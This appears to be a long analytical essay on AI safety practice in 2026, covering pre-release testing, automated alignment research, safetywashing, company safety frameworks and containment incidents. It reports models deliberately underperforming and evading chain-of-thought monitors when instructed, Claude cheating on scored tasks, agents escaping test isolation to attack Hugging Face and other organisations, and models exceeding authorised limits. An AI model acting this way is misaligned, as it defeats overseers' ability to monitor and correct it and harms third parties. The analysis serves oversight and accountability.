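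Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested mostly ordinary work while AISI tested a rare situation that gives a model an incentive to break rules. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenario, a million tasks would include 100 like it. In those 100, Astra would complete about 29 supply-chain attacks and Sol about six. Across the full million, at the rates OpenAI measured, Astra would produce about 627 serious flags and Sol about 1,346. Astra would misbehave less often but cause more of the worst incidents. Choosing between them would depend on how many lesser breaches are as bad as one successful attack on software that thousands of companies use.

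AISI's figures also come from a model without the classifiers used in the public version. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this type of attack, and the figures don't measure how many attacks would have got past those classifiers. The 29.2% is therefore a result about the model's training, not the whole product. AISI notes that developers may also need sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, and monitoring, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

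The monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI runs an automated monitor over all of Astra's internal work with tools, which alerts staff who can stop a task. Yet OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes complete acts of sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring even better in some tests. thezvi expects that reading the chain of thought has lost, or will soon lose, its value where it matters most, although he accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts. These tests show what the models can do when instructed, but are weaker evidence of how often a model would hide its reasoning unprompted.

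### Automated researchers against ten failures

In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of whether training can remove bad behaviour and whether AI can design that training. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as an alignment researcher on small open-weight models (about two to seven billion parameters). Five copies of Claude worked on each bad behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Claude never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude read the code in advance and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

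The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model avoids deception in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 30 points of a 40-point gap, or 75%. Each kind of failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 42%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, the geometric mean is zero. Methods that noticeably reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

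| Failure | What the model does wrong | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a loophole in the stated goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group decide what it writes | 60% |
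| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that Claude had not known about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always held in conversations simulated with Petri. These results make it unlikely that Claude had merely trained the models to pass particular tests.

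Claude also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Claude. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while Claude's result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because scores vary by chance, the highest of 150 will be somewhat inflated. Still, Claude cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the same money pays for far more attempts by Claude.

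### From small models to a commercial one

A further experiment is more relevant to safety practice at a frontier developer. The researchers asked the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72%.

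The 72% figure comes from directly comparing a commercial model with and without most of its alignment training, which is the comparison needed to test whether a safeguard is cosmetic. The comparison covers only these ten failures, but the training made a large difference on them. The 65% figure calls for more caution because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so part of the gain may be skill at that particular audit. In the experiments on small models, Petri was an independent check. Neither figure measures how the model behaves in rare and tempting situations like the one in which AISI placed Astra.

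A monitor found that Claude cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases Claude resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of the tests, or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning, but adds that this might not be true of future models. OpenAI's findings about Astra give some support to that concern.

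Automated alignment research worked here because a program could score every attempt. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research can't be scored this way. When people have to judge the work, training selects for mistakes that reviewers fail to notice. AIs doing the research may also make errors that no human would, or offer arguments that humans can't assess. Copies of a model share the same training and may all make the same mistake, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Together, such errors could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and limit their claim to measurable failures. They did not test whether the improvements last when a developer then trains the model for other tasks, as frontier developers do.

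### Measuring danger before release

Before a release, developers and government testers test what a model could do if misused. The results can change decisions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that the model could break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system, so it placed Astra in the highest category of cyber danger. OpenAI says it then encrypted stored copies of the model, restricted staff use at first, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

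Models outgrow the tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. A test that one generation always fails and the next always passes shows that capability has grown, but not by how much. AISI thinks both Astra models can probably do more than these results show.

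Other errors can make models look more or less capable than they are. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate their results. The access that Zero Energy gave the models by mistake had the same effect. But testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes the measured capability. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and no one can correct for it as long as models can deliberately underperform without being detected.

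### Safetywashing

Even an honest and accurate test can mislead people about why a model did well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. The paper examines how much of a model's score on a safety test can be predicted from its capability alone.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models of the time on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination, the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no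 relation, and −100% means exactly reversed rankings.

An invented case with five models shows the calculation. Higher scores are safer on all three tests.

| Model | Capability rank (5 is strongest) | Gives true answers | Refuses harmful requests | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 62 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 40 | 55 | 85 |
| D | 4 | 60 | 71 | 60 |
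| E | 5 | 70 | 66 | 40 |
| Correlation with capability | | 90% | 10% | −90% |

On true answers, models A to E rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 for safety. These ranks differ from the capability ranks by one place each for B and C, so the squared differences add up to 2. With five models, the correlation is 1 minus a twentieth of that sum, or 0.9. The sum is 18 for refusals, which gives a correlation of 0.1, and 38 for weapons knowledge, which gives −0.9.

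Suppose E's developer trains a larger model in the same way, and it scores 80 for true answers. The developer could advertise the ten extra points as safety progress, although they came with the larger model and without any safety work. If another developer releases a model exactly as capable as C that scores 65 where C scored 40, the 25 extra points can't be due to greater capability and may well be due to safety work.

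Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with their general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well people would like them, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Researchers treated both as tests of alignment. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another by only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench measured capability at least as well as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues regard a correlation below 40% as low, but they add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

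One objection is that a property can improve with capability and still be real safety. A model that knows more medicine suggests fewer dangerous doses, and patients benefit whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though such systems could do more harm if used maliciously. Their criticism is that an improvement that would have come anyway doesn't show that the developer's safety practice achieved anything, and gives no reason to expect safety to keep up with danger.

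The correlations are weak evidence because a company that can afford a larger model can usually also afford more safety work, so the two rankings would agree even if capability alone did nothing for safety. Training the same model in two ways can separate these explanations, while comparing models from different companies cannot. Chen and colleagues compared each small model with itself before and after 30 minutes of alignment training. They found gains of 26% to 96% without a stronger model to imitate, which are hard to dismiss as safetywashing. AISI's simulation showed the opposite relation. Each newer OpenAI model completed more attacks, so a developer could not present greater capability as safety progress on that test.

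### Results for each aim

Safeguards against misuse on the best-protected closed models have raised the time an expert needs to jailbreak them from minutes to hours, so the claim that safeguards don't work is false for those models. They do not stop a patient expert, and safeguards on open-weight models may not last. Their effect on crime is unknown, because testers measure how long a jailbreak takes them, not how many dangerous people give up. A developer could look for clues in its records of blocked accounts, but it can't track anyone who moves to another company's model.

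Alignment training changes behaviour substantially wherever researchers have a good test for the behaviour. Such training did not keep Astra within its limits in AISI's simulation. New or very rare failures often have no test to train against. Researchers on an earlier Anthropic study of automated alignment research concluded that designing evaluations was replacing having and testing ideas as the main obstacle.

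Testing a model before release can reveal a danger in time for the developer to act on it, as it did with Astra, but it cannot yet show that a danger is absent. If a model might recognise the test and hide its ability, a low score is poor evidence of safety, and repeating the same test would not strengthen that evidence.

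## Audits of what developers promise in writing

A test that reveals a danger helps only if the developer acts on the result. Developers write safety frameworks to decide what they will do before an approaching launch date makes the decision harder. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The pledge had no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead, so it is a good test of whether developers keep safety promises that put them at a disadvantage.

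### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework consists mostly of rules that require certain protections once a model reaches a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's thresholds is "High" capability in cybersecurity. Staff test a new model's hacking skills and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the protections it needs. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both reports, estimates how much risk would remain and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may do so without the group's participation.

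*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines who makes these decisions at twelve companies. The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic and covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Report on what the model can do | Goes to the Safety Advisory Group | Goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
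| Report on protections | Goes to the same group | Goes to the same two people |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Comments from staff and outside experts, but no standing committee |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | A board committee can reverse the decision | The board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports |

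At neither company does an outsider have to approve a release.

A complete framework would also explain why the required protections are strong enough. This requires the developer to state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Suppose that Halden, the invented developer, will accept one major cyberattack carried out with its model every ten years. It expects 200 criminals a year to try, and its tests suggest that one in 20 would succeed without safeguards, which makes ten attacks a year. Halden's safeguards must therefore stop 99% of those attacks. If it later lowers the requirement to 95%, outsiders can work out that it now accepts an attack every two years. Without a stated tolerance, they would see the lower percentage but couldn't tell how much more risk Halden was accepting.

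All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### What the frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

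One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the paper that supplied the standard. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The standard is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and could hardly call those provisions unworkable when competitors had already adopted them.

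The written commitments are weakest on who can stop a launch. Seven of the twelve companies had no written commitment to internal audit of AI risks, and eight had no executive responsible for overseeing those risks. Most also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a careless company with a long document can score higher than a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the document that usually contains them.

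Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of AI, object to the whole design of developers' safety frameworks. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argues that developers list the dangers they can foresee, set a threshold for each, and treat everything else as safe enough to ignore. They compare this to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines one can detect. They say a developer should also estimate how many mines it can't detect, and turn back if the total risk is too high. None of the five frameworks they examined includes a process for estimating probabilities.

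One of their examples comes from Anthropic. In the March 2025 version of its commitments, the company left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a "compelling case" that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and his co-authors argue that ignorance of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

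They also object that several developers treat a test result as the model's true ability, when a test can only show the least a model can do. Suppose Halden thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model has a dangerous skill, and it has a test that would detect the skill four times in five. If the model passes, there is still about a 5% chance that it has the skill. If the test would detect the skill only half the time, because the model can deliberately underperform, that chance is about 11%. Halden would act as if the chance were zero in both cases if its framework treated a pass as proof.

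The scoring by Stelling and colleagues supports much of the MIRI researchers' criticism. No company scored above 10% on having a process to identify new kinds of risk. The MIRI researchers judged versions of the developers' commitments from December 2023 to March 2025. OpenAI has since added deliberate underperformance to the risks it tracks, but adding to the list doesn't answer the objection that it leaves dangers out. The researchers also claim that an honest estimate would show that the risk of continuing is unacceptable, but this depends on their belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Developers that disagree could publish their own estimates. They haven't, perhaps because the number would be embarrassing, as the MIRI researchers suspect, or more simply because nobody knows how to calculate it.

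### Whether companies did what they signed

Before Seoul, the Biden administration had obtained eight commitments from AI companies, including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every question independently, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

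The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of about 17%, and 11 of the 16 published no evidence of it. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three points.

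The high marks are harder to interpret than the low ones. Companies scored 92% on marking images and sound as AI-made, largely because half of them made no models that generate either and so had nothing to mark. All 16 received credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. If the test is what a developer would have done without the measure, a good part of the 53% is cosmetic. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they changed because of a commitment, which would make that test much easier to apply.

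Compliance with the Seoul commitments is simpler to measure, because each company either published a safety framework or did not. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies. xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline.

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A. The table gives the overall result and the grades in two of the areas.

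| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest area. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy, and gave them better marks than the others mainly for their research. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition means little, since the company missed that grade by 0.02 points.

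The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so even a careful company can lose credit for disagreeing with that policy. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

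The Future of Life Institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true, so its grades are too generous to companies that exaggerate and too harsh on those that do more than they disclose. The companies' ranking is more reliable than their scores, because separate audits with different methods all put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. The scores depend almost entirely on the standard used. OpenAI scored 83% against the promises of 2023 and 33% against practice in other dangerous industries, and the seven reviewers gave it a C.

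### Rules that gave way

Averages can't show whether a developer follows a rule when it gets in the way of a launch. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presented that classification as a precaution. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment in the model itself. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

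According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only to a model that could also work independently over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher is not neutral either, since she writes for The Midas Project, which looks for broken safety promises.

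OpenAI interprets the rule as requiring the safeguards only after a model has shown that it can work independently for long periods, but the company says it has no robust way to measure that ability. On this reading, OpenAI can't tell when the safeguards apply. So either it broke its rule, or the rule depended on a measurement that OpenAI couldn't make reliably. Neither possibility shows that the model harmed anyone. But no independent body could rule on the question before the release, and OpenAI, which had the most to lose from a delay, decided it alone.

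Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming.

Google had promised to run new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released an improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that Google had run more and found the model safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects that the improved mode was already running on Gemini 3.1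 Pro. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it failed mainly to disclose them properly, which is less serious than xAI's failure.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing a model if it could not put the required protections in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

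Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. He said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result would force a ruinous stop, the people interpreting it have a strong reason to find the model harmless. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

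Karnofsky has a point that a developer may admit to a danger sooner if doing so doesn't force it to close. But his argument also supports most of what the critics allege about binding rules, since Anthropic removed the strict rule because following it would have cost too much. Anthropic had begun to retreat earlier. Collman and colleagues note that its policy once included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and that Anthropic had removed this promise by March 2025. Without that preparation, a pause costs the company more, which makes the pledge harder to keep.

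Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's scores. If Semafor's account of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is right, the training delay Anthropic announced in November was therefore probably its managers' decision rather than a requirement of the framework.

The US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for some of its rules, but weaker evidence that it can enforce them. When journalists asked Amodei about a military strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human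 had made the final decision.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic ties its promises to competitors' behaviour, and the institute's reviewers reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. They also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier frameworks' commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own.

There are reasonable arguments for such clauses. In an assurance game, a promise to be strict as long as others are can make joint restraint easier, and it is more believable than a promise to be strict whatever others do. Also, if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without protections, one company's strictness may achieve little.

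A company can easily meet the condition for relaxing its rules. If Halden may relax its rules when any competitor has weaker ones, a single careless company can release all the others from their promises. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework, so a developer looking for an excuse could already find one. The defence works better for a clause that also requires a company to tighten its rules when a rival does. A clause that only permits relaxation lets standards fall step by step without anyone breaking a promise. It also makes the claim that slowing down is infeasible partly self-fulfilling, because each company writes into its rules that it will not hold back alone.

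### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of oversight in the accord. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including their potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks and for unauthorised hacking. An internal team is to check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check them as well. An independent committee of the board is to receive both sets of findings and make sure managers correct any problems.

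This would be a real change for several signatories. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia in 2025 contained no commitment to internal audits of AI risks. Those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI barely mentioned external audits. Of the six companies, only OpenAI had documented strong oversight by a board committee.

But the signatories left out almost everything that would make an audit hard to pass. The Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Companies choose and pay their own auditors. The board committee isn't required to do anything specific when an auditor finds a serious danger. No agency supervises the agreement, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord also doesn't limit the speed of development,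 which is the omission Gan modelled.

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Gallagher has a more basic objection to audits in general. If a company deliberately writes easy rules for itself, an auditor will report that it complies with them.

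Defenders answer that other industries rely on the same arrangement. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies have managers who run controls, an internal team that tests them, outsiders who test them again and a board that oversees the results. A law requiring working controls and independent tests would last longer than one prescribing every technical safeguard, which might be out of date within months. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

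The comparison with finance supports audits more than it supports this Accord. In the United States, the accounting rules that auditors apply are written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, and not by the companies being audited. AI has no equivalent yet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests a partial remedy: the company, or a firm it hires, first turns each vague promise into specific controls. Halden might replace "appropriate protection of model weights" with a list of the people who have access and a monthly check of that list. A reviewer could then say clearly whether Halden had complied, though Halden would still have chosen the standard.

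### Copied rules and binding law

Amodei predicts a "race to the top" in which good rules spread, and to some extent they have. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks. Without Anthropic's early example, governments might have had no model to offer other developers.

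This supports a weaker version of Amodei's theory. Governments asked for the frameworks at a summit, so competition for staff and customers doesn't fully explain why companies wrote them. The copying was also shallow. If companies readily adopted one another's best provisions, the median score would be close to 54%, not 18%. Weaker rules can spread too. One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is hard to prove, since the other companies faced the same competition and might have retreated anyway. But if Anthropic's example helped spread pause pledges, its retreat may also have encouraged others to drop them.

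Laws have since turned some of these promises, which were voluntary in 2023, into duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the AI Office.

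The legal duty is still light. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate a $1 million fine equals less than half an hour of revenue. A fine might still damage a company's reputation or give a court evidence in another case.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher reports that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause two months later without breaking the law.

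The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the freedom SB 53 leaves to companies is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. He may be right about technical details such as which test to use for hacking skills. A legislature could leave those details to engineers and still require companies to attach a protection to each threshold and to explain publicly why they are weakening a protection.

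## Incidents, pauses and delays in 2026

Written rules leave most decisions about danger to the developer. In 2026 the leading developers had to make several such decisions within a few months, because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. They paused training, withheld finished models and postponed new ones. If their safety practice is a fig leaf, we would expect them to have made only small changes, and none that hurt them. We would also expect any company that stopped to have fallen behind its leading competitors if competition makes restraint infeasible.

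### Break-ins during testing

In July OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its agents could hack. The main safeguard, isolation, should have cut each agent off from the others and from outside systems. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

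The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July. The next day OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems, so some of this activity went unnoticed, or at least undisclosed, for three months or more. Spot checks would probably have missed it. If three of the 141,000 runs contained a break-in, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one.

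Meta and Google had similar cases. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during tests by the security firm Irregular, after a "misconfiguration" gave the model internet access. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test. According to KTVU, Google made the disclosure after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

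None of these models was working for a customer, so the break-ins provide little evidence about the safeguards on public products. But they show that four leading developers could not reliably contain models in their own tests. OpenAI presumably let so many agents practise hacking at once because it trusted the isolation. If so, the isolation was worse than cosmetic, because it led the company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

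The companies changed their systems afterwards. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also began blocking most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which it arguably should have done already.

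The new tools did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause within five days. It had taken about four weeks to announce a pause after the July attack. The Associated Press linked the September pause to a different discovery, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The research lab Transluce also found attempts to hack a Canadian government site. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

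### What stopped and what carried on

Anthropic had begun restricting its Mythos model before any of these break-ins became public. It withheld the model from February to June, having called it too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of Anthropic, an unauthorised group gained access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier seemed "sort of paused". In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

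At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic postponed pre-training in November. The table compares these cases.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Cost | What a rival did meanwhile |
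|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Public release of Mythos | Work on newer models and sales of others | Danger of public access | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training for deployment; its largest planned run until 28 August | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, whose launch began on 3 September | Security and possible misalignment | At least two weeks of that training | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
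| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Outside cyber tests and the riskier training environments | Training of another unreleased model | Alignment and security | Several weeks of that training | OpenAI prepared to launch Astra |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on weaker models | An agent had escaped its limits | "A real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
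| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Sales of one version | Anthropic sold Claude Opus 5.5, released in September |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller research runs and product launches | Protection of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks on that model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

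OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which works with tools, so the pause must have ended for that model within about two months. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI has resumed everything it stopped.

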